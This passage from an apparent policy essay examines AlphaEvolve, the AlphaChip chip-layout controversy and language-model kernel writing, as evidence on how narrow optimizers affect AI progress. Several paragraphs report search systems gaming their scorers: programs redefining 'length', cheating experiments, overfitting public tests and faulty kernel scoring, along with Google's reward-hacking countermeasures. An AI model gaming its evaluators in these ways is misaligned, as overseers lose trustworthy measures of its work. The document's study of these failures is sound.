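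Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, because training involves much more than running this kernel. The search took days, while engineers had needed months according to the white paper, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement. The rule selects tile sizes and doesn't change the arithmetic, so a poor rule could have slowed the kernel but couldn't have made its results incorrect.

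In another case, AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimized and that people seldom touch. The code carries out attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the others. For one configuration of one heavily used model, AlphaEvolve made the attention kernel 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. These gains apply to running a finished model on GPUs, not to training one. Because the edits could have introduced errors, the system compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

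AlphaEvolve's result in chip design was small. It removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. TPU designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming chip. But the tools that later turn a circuit description into a physical design independently found the same redundancy, so the change may not have improved the finished chip. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) credit AlphaEvolve with accelerating the design of the next TPUs and don't mention that the later tools found the same redundancy.

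### How much depends on the language model

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve were necessary by removing them one at a time. On the matrix problem they tried five reduced versions:

- The model always received the original program, so nothing evolved.
- The prompt contained no added background.
- The system did not evolve its own prompt advice.
- It could change only the error function instead of the whole file.
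- A single small language model wrote all the edits.

Every version did clearly worse than the full system with the same computing budget. In a smaller test on the sphere problem, removing evolution or the background also worsened the results.

The result for the small model matters most for the proposed ban. FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models, while AlphaEvolve got better as the underlying model improved. An optimizer of this kind therefore gets stronger whenever somebody builds a stronger general model, without any work on the optimizer. A ban that held back general models would hold back AlphaEvolve too. The evidence is limited to one mathematical problem, with three runs per setting, so we can't infer from it how much worse AlphaEvolve would have done on Google's kernels or scheduling with a small model.

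AlphaEvolve also creates a feedback loop, because Gemini writes the edits that speed up Gemini's own training. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far moderate and say each cycle takes months. They also propose training the next Gemini models to reproduce what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help.

### From internal tool to product

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system found better policies for deciding which data to drop from a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. It also reduced extra writes to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, describes a circuit so counterintuitive and efficient that it went straight into the next TPUs. The post establishes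 that AlphaEvolve is regularly used in chip design, but not how valuable it is there, because it gives no figures for the area, power or design time saved.

Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and to all of them in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after three weeks and nearly 6,000 candidates. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to write GPU kernels for its supercomputer Frontier. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that all of these figures come from Google or its customers and that no independent benchmarks exist. Klarna gained 100% and Google 1%, probably because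 Google had already tuned its pipeline more by hand. If so, the leading AI developers have the least to gain from each such search, because they tune their training the most.

The sale also matters for Aguirre's tiers, since Google could hardly argue that it has not deployed a service open to every cloud customer.

Restricting Google's version would not make the method unavailable. OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation, appeared in 2025. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists six more open frameworks, including ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. Users need only a language model and an evaluator of their own.

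### What the searches actually change

Pelleriti and colleagues examined whether a search had found a new algorithm or just better numbers for an old one, which the final score alone doesn't show. They studied 121 runs of four open systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) with five language models. The 16 tasks were mathematical constructions and programming contests. They recorded every program and had a language model sort the edits into nine types. The model's labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 200.

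The most common edits changed numerical settings. Three rarer types were the most likely to raise the score: adding an outside software library, making the code more efficient, and changing its structure. The odds of improvement were 3.6 times as high for edits that added a library as for other edits, and about 1.6 times as high for the other two types. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share rose over the course of the run in 118 of the 121 runs.

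Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of the progress was just tuning. They took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs, kept their structure, and tuned their numbers using only 24 trials per program of Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses past trials to choose the next one. The tuned programs matched or beat the best score of the full run in 13 of the 15 cases compared. On one geometry problem, the tuned program scored 0.886, while the full run had reached 0.521. The later rounds of these searches were mostly doing work that a much simpler method can do with fewer resources.

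This supports the suspicion that such searches level off, at least on these tasks. A run finds a few good structural ideas and then spends much of its time adjusting them. AlphaEvolve may not do the same, because each run here had only 100 rounds, while AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples, and none of the tasks involved kernels or chips. Tuning can also matter a lot when the program runs on thousands of accelerators, as the tile-size rule does.

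In the programming contests, some systems had a different weakness, which was overfitting to the public tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs on the contests' private tests and found that, on at least 30% of their problems, two of the four systems had raised their public scores but not their private ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

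### The evaluator and the people behind it

Sometimes the search exploits the evaluator outright, as H59 did in Eurisko. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran over 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. One found that a candidate program had defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Others often discovered that an experiment that seemed to be going well was cheating. This problem is milder than Lenat's because AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but a program can still mislead the evaluator that runs it.

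Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends rejecting programs with commands that could inspect or alter their surroundings, hiding the scoring code from the language model, and running each program twice on the same input to check that the answers agree. A program that finishes in microseconds has probably memorized the answer.

A correct evaluator can still be useless if it gives the search no direction. One mathematician in the study wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. The number of planes is a whole number, so almost every change left the score the same. DeepMind's team suggested giving credit for cutting most of the edges, with a large penalty for each one missed, so that partial progress would count. Designing such a score takes skill and an understanding of both the problem and how the search behaves. People also choose the problem, write or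 approve the starting program, decide when to stop, and check the result before anyone uses it.

Coding agents are starting to do some of this work. Google Cloud's *Use case implementation guidelines* include the option of having an agent design the experiment and build the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* includes a sample instruction asking such an agent to evolve a loss function (the error that training reduces) so that it converges better on a benchmark. In the mathematicians' study, an assistant of this kind made it much easier to begin, but its first setup was often wrong, and users usually ran more than one experiment on a problem. If agents become reliable at this, people will have much less to do, but a general model would then be deciding what to measure. In the strong version of the argument, a collection of narrow tools can do that research work without a general model.

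The need for an evaluator also rules out some problems. Novikov and colleagues exclude work that requires manual experiments, which includes much of natural science. Language models can grade qualities such as simplicity, but the team has not optimized AlphaEvolve to judge ideas this way. Software whose purpose is hard to quantify is also a poor fit, as are questions such as whether a new model gives sound advice over a long conversation.

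The compute needed to test each candidate is another limit, and it applies directly to training general models. AlphaEvolve can use roughly 100 compute-hours to test one candidate. The example run at Aguirre's cap, with 320,000 chips working for 90 days, takes about 700 million chip-hours, or seven million times as much. Nobody can repeat a run like that for every candidate, so a search for better training methods has to score its candidates on much smaller runs. Its results are useful only if they carry over to the large one.

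## Reinforcement learning for chip layout

Fully testing a chip layout, like fully testing a new training method, takes too long to repeat thousands of times. Commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a single layout. Google's AlphaChip instead learns from a rough score that a computer can calculate quickly. It contains no language model and only arranges circuit components, so it is a much clearer case of a narrow optimizer than AlphaEvolve. Google has used it in several generations of TPUs, but researchers still disagree about whether it beats older methods.

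### From specification to factory

Engineers start from a specification and describe the chip's logic in a hardware language such as Verilog. Verification engineers check, largely by simulation, that the logic meets the specification. Synthesis software then turns the description into a list of the components and the connections between them, called a netlist. Layout, also called physical design, gives every component and wire a position on the silicon. The last step before manufacturing is tape-out, when the company sends the finished design to the factory.

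A chip like the TPU has dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores, and engineers lay out each one separately. A block can contain a few hundred macros (large components such as memory arrays) and millions of standard cells (tiny logic gates). Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. A poor arrangement lengthens the wires, which uses more power and delays signals, or forces too many wires through the same gap.

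Macro placement is only the first part of layout. Software then places the standard cells, distributes the clock signal, routes the wires, and adjusts the circuit until signals arrive on time. If the result is bad, engineers move the macros and try again.

### How AlphaChip places macros

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, a paper in *Nature*, treated macro placement as a game. The board is a grid laid over the block, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average. The program places one macro per move, starting with the largest:

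- The state describes the netlist, the macros already on the grid, the macro to place next, and the cells where it could go.
- An action puts the center of that macro in one cell. The program can't choose cells where the macro would overlap another one or fill the area beyond a set density.
- The reward is zero until all the macros are in place. A simple method that treats connections as springs then positions the standard cells, in a few thousand clusters, and the program calculates the score.

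AlphaChip chooses moves with a graph neural network because netlists vary greatly in size and structure, and this kind of network can take any set of connected components as input. Each component starts with a list of numbers for its type, size and position. The network computes new numbers for each connection from the two components it joins, then new numbers for each component from the average of its connections. After several rounds, a component's numbers also carry information about parts of the netlist a few connections away. Further layers turn these numbers into a probability for each grid cell. Training raises the probability of moves that led to better scores than expected.

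The score is

R = −W − λC − γD,

where W is the estimated wire length, C the congestion in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and D the density. Mirhoseini and colleagues set both weights, λ and γ, to 0.01. To estimate the wire for a group of connected components, the program takes the smallest rectangle of cells that contains them all and adds its width to its height:

(max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1).

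Suppose a block has a 4×4 grid and three macros, A, B and C, each connected to the other two. If A is at (1, 1) and B is at (4, 1), the rectangle around them is four cells wide and one high, so the wire length of their connection is counted as 4 + 1 = 5. The table compares two placements. The total wire length is divided by 100 to bring it closer to the scale of the other terms, and the congestion and density values are invented.

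| Placement of A, B, C | Wire length | W | C | D | R with weights of 0.01 | R with weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: (1, 1), (4, 1), (4, 4) | 5 + 5 + 8 = 18 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.190 | −0.68 |
| Compact: (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.116 | −0.90 |

With weights of 0.01, the compact placement scores better, and with weights of 0.5, the spread one does. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, set both weights to 0.5 when they tested the code Google had released. People have to decide how much extra wire to accept to avoid crowding, and the search then optimizes for that trade-off.

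AlphaChip also learns from earlier chips. The team first trained the graph network to predict the scores of 10,000 existing placements. They then pretrained the whole system for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks. For a new block, the pretrained system can produce a placement in less than a second, or it can train on that block for a few hours, which usually gives a better placement. Pretraining on 20 blocks gave better results than pretraining on two or five.

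### The results in Nature

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks left out of its earlier training, after training it further on each block for up to six hours on 16 GPUs. They compared its placements with those used in the previous production chip, which had taken the TPU team months. In the table, delay is how late the slowest signal arrives, in trillionths of a second. Lower is better for every measure.

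| Block | Delay: engineers | Delay: AlphaChip | Power (W): engineers | Power (W): AlphaChip | Wire (m): engineers | Wire (m): AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 84 | 3.74 | 3.59 | 51.12 | 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 | 59 | 3.56 | 3.13 | 62.92 | 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 | 11 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 20.74 | 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 | 52 | 2.17 | 2.21 | 29.16 | 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 | 68 | 3.23 | 3.28 | 37.99 | 36.59 |

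AlphaChip's layouts had a lower worst delay than the engineers' in all five blocks, but a higher total delay in three. On average they used about 3% less power and 2% less wire, though much of that gain came from block 2. These results fit the paper's description of the layouts as "superior or comparable" to human ones, but the main advantage it reports is the time saved.

The team also ran RePlAce, a leading academic program that models components as electric charges that repel each other. It finished in under an hour on one processor, but three of its five layouts broke the limits on delay or congestion. The other comparison was with simulated annealing, a 1980s method that makes random changes to a layout. It keeps the improvements and, early on, some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. In an earlier version of the work, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement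 Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) found that annealing gave 14% more wire and 24% more congestion than their own method. The dispute is largely about whether these comparisons were fair.

### The dispute

Some of the first objections came from inside Google. In 2022 a second team there, with the placement specialist Igor Markov as a coauthor, wrote a paper arguing that well-implemented annealing beat AlphaChip. Google declined to publish it. A researcher who had alleged fraud lost his job and sued the company. According to a declaration filed in the case, he had told an investigator that he had no evidence of fraud.

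Cheng, Kahng and their colleagues at the University of California, San Diego presented the first version of their assessment in 2023. Google had released code but not its TPU blocks. Two pieces of the code were available only in compiled form, so the team wrote its own versions of them. The team trained AlphaChip from scratch on openly available processor designs. Both annealing and a commercial program from the chip design software maker Cadence did better than AlphaChip.

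In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined these results with those of the second Google team. He pointed out that the claim of six hours left out pretraining time, that *Nature* had published results for only five of the 20 available blocks, and that the score doesn't include signal timing, so there is little reason to credit AlphaChip with improving it. He also objected that AlphaChip can place macros only on a grid. On one public benchmark with many small macros, its layout needed 60% more wire than the layout from RePlAce, which can put macros anywhere.

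In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the San Diego team had not really tested their method. They said the team had skipped pretraining, so AlphaChip had not learned from any chips beforehand. In Google's own tests, AlphaChip without pretraining took 48 hours to approach what the pretrained version did in six. They also said the team had used a twentieth as many processes for collecting experience, stopped training too early, and tested on older chip technologies where crowding is a different problem. The reply also described a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks, in which engineers ranked layouts without knowing where they came from. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. *Nature* had investigated the complaints and, in September 2024, published an addendum that upheld the paper.

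Neither side is neutral. Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce and had reviewed the *Nature* paper. Goldie and colleagues, who are defending their best-known work, complain that Markov did not disclose his part in the second Google team's paper or his later job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

The San Diego team then repeated and extended its experiments. The update, which describes the situation as of November 2025, deals with most of the objections:

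| | Google (2021) | Cheng and colleagues, first version | Cheng and colleagues, update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20 blocks for 48 hours | None | Google's released model, pretrained on 20 TPU blocks |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

They also trained AlphaChip for twice as long as recommended. Across nine combinations of processor and chip technology, annealing got the best result in six on the score that AlphaChip optimizes, and Cadence's program needed the least wire in eight. Human experts mostly beat AlphaChip on the larger designs. AlphaChip did better than annealing on total delay in six of the nine combinations. On Ariane, a small processor and the only design that Google itself has published, annealing used 14% less wire than the pretrained AlphaChip, and Cadence's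 program used 21% less.

The differences in computing time were much larger. For a processor called BlackParrot, the pretrained AlphaChip needed about 21,500 CPU-hours, counting a GPU as ten CPUs, while annealing needed 900 and Cadence's program fewer than three.

Results for the same processor show that the score can be misleading. Of the six methods tested on the 45 nm version, annealing had the best score but the worst total delay, while the human layout had the worst score and the best total delay. In a separate test on 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, the score was moderately correlated with final wire length (0.40) but hardly at all with total delay (0.09). Goldie and colleagues had answered a similar finding by pointing out that language models also train on a noisy signal, predicting the next word, and still become useful. But lower loss in language models has reliably gone with better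 abilities, whereas among good layouts a better AlphaChip score is a poor guide to timing.

The update is the best public evidence, and it counts against the claim that AlphaChip is better than older methods. It does not settle how well Google's internal version works on TPU blocks, which are secret. Google's blind test used TPU blocks, but nobody outside the company can check it, and the commercial tools have had years of development since 2020. The value of pretraining is also still disputed. In the update, pretraining did not noticeably speed up training on Ariane, but it let AlphaChip handle a version four times as large, on which training from scratch had failed.

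Layout was already highly automated without machine learning. If an ordinary algorithm can match AlphaChip, then AlphaChip has added little to the speed of AI development, and restricting programs like it under the proposed ban would not slow that development much.

### Use in TPUs

Goldie and colleagues list the layouts that went into finished designs:

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
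| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium (the sixth-generation TPU) | October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion (a general-purpose processor) | March 2024 | 7 |

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that AlphaChip's advantage over the TPU team's own layouts grew with each TPU generation, and that the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its most advanced chips.

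Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because TPUs are a multibillion-dollar project and it took the researchers a long time to win the chip team's trust. Their answer is convincing on this point, since the engineers would hardly have accepted 25 layouts in one chip if they had been clearly worse than their own. But we can't infer from Google's use of the layouts how much better they were than what a current commercial tool would have produced, or how much faster the TPUs became.

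### Commercial tools and general models

Chip-design software has hundreds of settings, and engineers used to try combinations by hand. Tools from two big software suppliers, Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus, use machine learning to search these settings across many stages of the design, but leave placement itself to conventional algorithms. This is closer to a hyperparameter search than to AlphaChip, which treats placement as a game.

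Academic work on learned placement has continued. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip for needing too many trials, since it gets no reward until it has placed the last macro. The paper proposes learning the reward from human experts' layouts, which reflect concerns such as power delivery that a wire-length score misses.

Language models are now used in the stages before layout. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of electronic design automation (EDA) agents, covers systems that write Verilog, operate chip design software, or help prove that a circuit is correct. The suppliers now sell such agents. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites two launches from February 2026: Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent for design and verification, and a similar set of tools for Siemens's verification software, Questa One. A language model also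 produced AlphaEvolve's small edit to a TPU circuit.

In July 2026 Intel announced that it would use Google's Gemini models throughout the company and bring custom agents into its chip development. Intel expects the agents to speed up its design cycles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel says it's going to lean on Google's Gemini to help automate* (2026). The speedup is not yet a measured result, but the plan matters for the argument because a general model would be helping to design the hardware.

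Goldie and Mirhoseini have moved in the same direction with the company they founded, Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to drastically shorten the time it takes to design chips and to improve chips, software and models together. The company trained a language model from scratch for its design platform, then released a general-purpose version. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that this version scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. Among the other American models with downloadable weights that it lists, the highest score was 80.1, from a model with 501 billion weights.

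Ripple has 65 billion weights and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × N × D, its training took about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of Aguirre's cap and less than half the European Union's threshold. The team that built one of the best-known narrow optimizers found it worthwhile to build a general model for the same job, and needed comparatively little computation to do it. If others reach the same conclusion, a ban on strong general systems would also slow chip design, because the narrow tools that remained legal would be weaker.

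### How much time faster layout saves

There is no good public breakdown of how long each stage of designing an AI chip takes. Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that chips take years to design, so engineers have to guess two to five years ahead what AI models will need. In that paper they wrote that placing macros by hand takes several weeks per block, but in *Nature* they wrote that it takes months. Engineers work on many blocks at once, so we can't simply add these times up.

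Suppose a chip takes 30 months from specification to volume production, and six of these go to layout, including two for macro placement. Instant macro placement would save two months, or 7%. If every part of layout were instant, the saving would be 20%. These figures are illustrative and probably overstate the savings, because layout overlaps with other work. Engineers start arranging blocks while colleagues are still fixing the logic, and if verification finishes last, a faster layout doesn't bring the tape-out forward.

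Verification often takes the longest. Software can be patched after release, but fixing a bug in silicon may mean making new masks (the stencils used to print the circuit) and waiting months for another batch. Companies therefore put a very large share of a project's effort into checking. AI that writes Verilog faster can add to this work, since somebody has to check the additional designs. Agents that do the verification could save much more time than AlphaChip, if people can trust their results.

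After tape-out, most of the remaining time goes to physical work. A wafer for an advanced chip goes through many hundreds of steps over roughly three months or more. The chips then need packaging and testing, and the company has to install them in data centers and get the software working. Google announced the TPU v5e for cloud customers in August 2023, three years after the tape-out date that Goldie and colleagues give. The gap was a little over two years for the v5p and about a year and a half for Trillium. Google may have used the chips internally before then, and business decisions may have caused some of the delay, but saving a few weeks in layout is little compared with these gaps.

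AI can design a chip quickly when the design does not have to be fabricated. In August 2026 the start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that its system designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood is running AI models on an FPGA, the kind of rewirable chip that Adrian Thompson used for his evolved circuit. Using an FPGA avoids custom layout and fabrication, but the result is considerably slower and less efficient than a dedicated chip. Redwood would still need custom layout and fabrication to compete with a TPU in a data center.

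Faster layout could lead to chips that do more computation for their price, even if they arrive at about the same time. If a program can arrange a block in hours, architects can lay out many versions of a chip and pick the best, where previously they had time to try only a few. Mirhoseini and colleagues expected this to matter a great deal, because changing the architecture can affect performance far more than moving the macros. Architects need a fast and reasonably accurate program for this, and in the San Diego tests Cadence's program was faster than AlphaChip and usually better.

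## Automated writing of accelerator kernels

Developers can run a faster kernel within hours on the accelerators they already own, whereas a better chip layout is useful only after a factory has made the chip. Kernels are also easy to score, because a computer can run one in milliseconds and time it. Since 2025, many research groups and companies have had language models write kernels. The reported speedups range from a few percent to a hundredfold. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the developers compared their kernels with, and some of it comes from faulty scoring.

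### Why the same mathematics runs at different speeds

An accelerator has a large main memory, which is slow compared with its arithmetic units, and small amounts of much faster memory close to those units. A kernel brings numbers in from main memory, calculates with them and writes the results back. Its arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations it does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The roofline bound gives the highest speed it can reach:

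attainable speed = min(peak compute, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

A kernel is compute-bound if peak compute is the smaller term, and memory-bound if the other one is.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the figures for multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100. The chip can do about 990 trillion operations per second on these numbers and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The multiplication takes 2 × 4096³ operations and moves at least 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, because the kernel must read both input matrices and write the result. The table compares this with a ReLU, a common step in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, applied to a matrix of the same size.

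| | Matrix multiplication | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 137 billion | 17 million |
| Bytes moved | 101 million | 67 million |
| Arithmetic intensity (operations per byte) | 1,365 | 0.25 |
| Bandwidth × intensity (trillion operations/s) | 4,570 | 0.84 |
| Attainable speed (trillion operations/s) | 990 | 0.84 |
| Shortest possible time | 0.14 ms | 0.02 ms |

The multiplication involves about 8,000 times as much arithmetic as the ReLU but takes only seven times as long. The ReLU is memory-bound, so even a perfectly written kernel leaves more than 99.9% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

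Fusion avoids some of this waste. If one kernel does the multiplication and applies the ReLU before writing the result, the ReLU needs no memory traffic of its own, and the minimum time for the pair drops from 0.16 to 0.14 ms. The gain is larger for a chain of simple steps. Three operations like the ReLU take at least 0.06 ms as separate kernels and 0.02 ms as one.

Tiling reduces memory traffic within a single operation without changing the multiplications and additions it performs. A naive kernel might fetch a whole row and a whole column from main memory for every number in the result. That would move 275 billion bytes and take 82 ms, nearly 600 times the minimum. A kernel that works on tiles of 128×128 results fetches 128 rows and 128 columns per tile and uses each 128 times, which cuts the traffic to about 2 billion bytes and the time to 0.64 ms. The chip's caches can remove much of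 the remaining traffic.

Experts have taken years to make such improvements for complicated operations. According to *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the attention step in language models, appeared five years after the transformer architecture it was written for. Its second version ran 47% less efficiently on the H100 than on the older A100, and the version written for the H100 used an entirely different algorithm.

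### Tuning a template and writing a kernel

Autotuners are the older way to automate some of this work. An engineer writes a kernel as a template with a few settings left open, such as the height and width of the tiles, the number of threads, and how early to fetch the next data. The autotuner times the combinations on the chip and keeps the fastest. Five heights, five widths, four thread counts and three fetching schedules make 300 variants, which a computer can test in minutes. But an autotuner cannot fuse two operations if the engineer wrote separate templates for them, and it cannot invent a different algorithm.

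Compilers go somewhat further. PyTorch, which most researchers use to write neural networks, normally runs each operation as a separate kernel (eager mode). Its compiler, torch.compile, can automatically fuse many operations using rules that people wrote.

A language-model agent receives the PyTorch code and writes a new kernel, usually in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for its GPUs, or in Triton, a simpler language that handles some of the memory management. It runs the kernel, reads the error messages and timings, and revises the code. It can change the tiling, the order of the steps or the algorithm, and often leaves a few settings for an autotuner to choose. Such rewriting can make the kernel's output wrong, unlike a change of tile size, so the evaluator has to check the output as well as the running time.

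### KernelBench and METR's study

Ouyang and colleagues, among them Azalia Mirhoseini of AlphaChip, gave language models 250 PyTorch programs to speed up. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences that a kernel could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete networks. The evaluator compares each new program with the original on five random inputs and then times both. The score combines correctness and speed:

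fast_p = share of tasks for which the kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline.

Suppose a model writes four kernels. Three are correct, with speedups of 0.8, 1.5 and 3, and one runs ten times as fast but gives wrong answers. Then fast_0 is 75%, fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 25%. The following scores are for fast_1 against eager PyTorch on an Nvidia L40S GPU:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
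|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI o1, one attempt | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1, one attempt | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1, ten rounds with error messages and timings | 43% | 72% | 18% |

The models did best on Level 2, where they could fuse operations. Level 1 offered less room for improvement because PyTorch's single operations mostly call kernels that experts have already tuned. The most surprising result was a 13-fold speedup for multiplying a matrix by a diagonal one, which the model's kernel achieved by scaling each row and skipping the zeros.

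METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) showed how much the results depend on effort. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, removed 45 flawed tasks from KernelBench and added 14 based on more recent models such as DeepSeek-V3. Its agent ran eight attempts at a time, started new ones from earlier results, and made up to 300 attempts per task. On an H100, OpenAI's o3-mini sped up the code 1.81 times on average. The average rose to 2.01 times when METR took the best result from any model on each task. The agents in the original KernelBench averaged 1.05 by the same measure. If every attempt at a task failed, METR counted the speedup as 1, so the average could not fall below 1.

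Optimizing a program with o3-mini paid for itself if the program would otherwise run for more than 27 hours on an H100. A human expert costs thousands of dollars per kernel, so hiring one pays off only for much longer runs. METR concluded that agents could help small projects that could never afford a kernel engineer.

METR did not conclude that its agents could replace the engineers at leading AI companies. It compared their kernels with plain PyTorch, on tasks that used one GPU and covered only running a model, not training it. A kernel passed if its outputs were within 0.01 of the original's. METR estimated that a leading company spends about five engineer-years optimizing how each model architecture runs. The agents never wrote anything as sophisticated as FlashAttention-2 and could not adapt that kernel to new requirements. These limits applied to the models of early 2025, and today's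 models are much stronger.

### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta uses such agents in production. *KernelEvolve* (Meta's KernelEvolve team, 2025) describes a system that writes Triton kernels for the models that choose advertisements. A language model, such as Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or one of Meta's own, drafts several kernels and revises the promising ones, using timings and a library of notes on each chip. A kernel's score is the running time of compiled PyTorch divided by the kernel's running time, or zero if the kernel fails the correctness test.

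KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks, and for 160 basic operations on each of Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI350 and Meta's MTIA v3. In production, its kernels ran 1.2 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch, and Meta reports that development now takes hours instead of weeks.

The most informative result concerns a convolution, an operation that slides a small filter along a sequence. The team compared its kernel with PyTorch's standard version and with a workaround that engineers commonly use to reach a faster, expert-tuned library. These are the speedups on an H100 with 16-bit numbers:

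| Input (batch × channels in × channels out × length) | Over standard PyTorch | Over the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| 2048 × 96 × 96 × 200 (used in production) | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| 32 × 64 × 64 × 512 | 2.19 | 1.41 |
| 32 × 256 × 256 × 1024 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| 64 × 768 × 768 × 1024 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Much of the gain came from fusion. Standard PyTorch launched five kernels, several of which only rearranged data in memory, while KernelEvolve's version launched two. But on the largest input, KernelEvolve's version took twice as long as the workaround. That doesn't matter to Meta if its models never use such inputs, but a general-purpose library would need many specialized kernels, or a slower one that handles every input. There was also little to gain on some basic operations. Finding the maximum and dividing stayed at about PyTorch's speed, and addition remained slower.

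KernelEvolve can write kernels that a new chip lacks, as well as improve on existing ones. Meta's advertising models use over 200 operations just to prepare data, and if one of them has no kernel for a new chip, the model can't run entirely on that chip. Meta gave the system documentation on its MTIA chips, which are absent from the language models' training data, and it wrote the missing kernels. This matters for Aguirre's proposal because enforcement depends on suitable chips being scarce. Many chips are unsuitable partly because they lack software, and agents like KernelEvolve can write that software.

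### Unoptimized code and expert kernels

A twofold speedup over eager PyTorch may only match what an ordinary compiler achieves automatically. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that language models can beat eager PyTorch where fusion saves memory traffic, but rarely beat automatic compilation on compute-bound operations. Agents trained specifically to write CUDA, however, have beaten torch.compile on nearly all of KernelBench's original tasks. Their training probably explains part of the difference, and weaknesses in the original tasks may explain some of the rest.

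Newer benchmarks use harder baselines. *FastKernels* (2026) compares agents' kernels with those in the leading software for running language models, and requires them to fit into that software without changes. It also mentions SOL-ExecBench, which scores kernels against the physical limits of Nvidia's B200 chip. Unlike a comparison with slow code, such a score shows how much faster a kernel could still get.

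Fewer measurements use expert code as the baseline, and the gains are usually smaller. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain on a Gemini kernel is one example. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports another. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, and specialists had already tuned the code for Google's TPUs. In 24 hours on 100 TPU v5e chips, AlphaEvolve made one central operation 2.5 times as fast and two others 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest single improvement came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats, which almost halved the running time. Such oversights are probably rarer in the kernels that train language models, because far more people have worked on those than on encryption for TPUs.

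The leading AI companies also test their models on writing kernels. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a kernel task in the AI research group of its autonomy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That rating covers AI research as a whole, so a model could write excellent kernels and still fall below the threshold. The most useful comparison would be between the models' kernels and those the companies use for their own training runs, which they keep secret.

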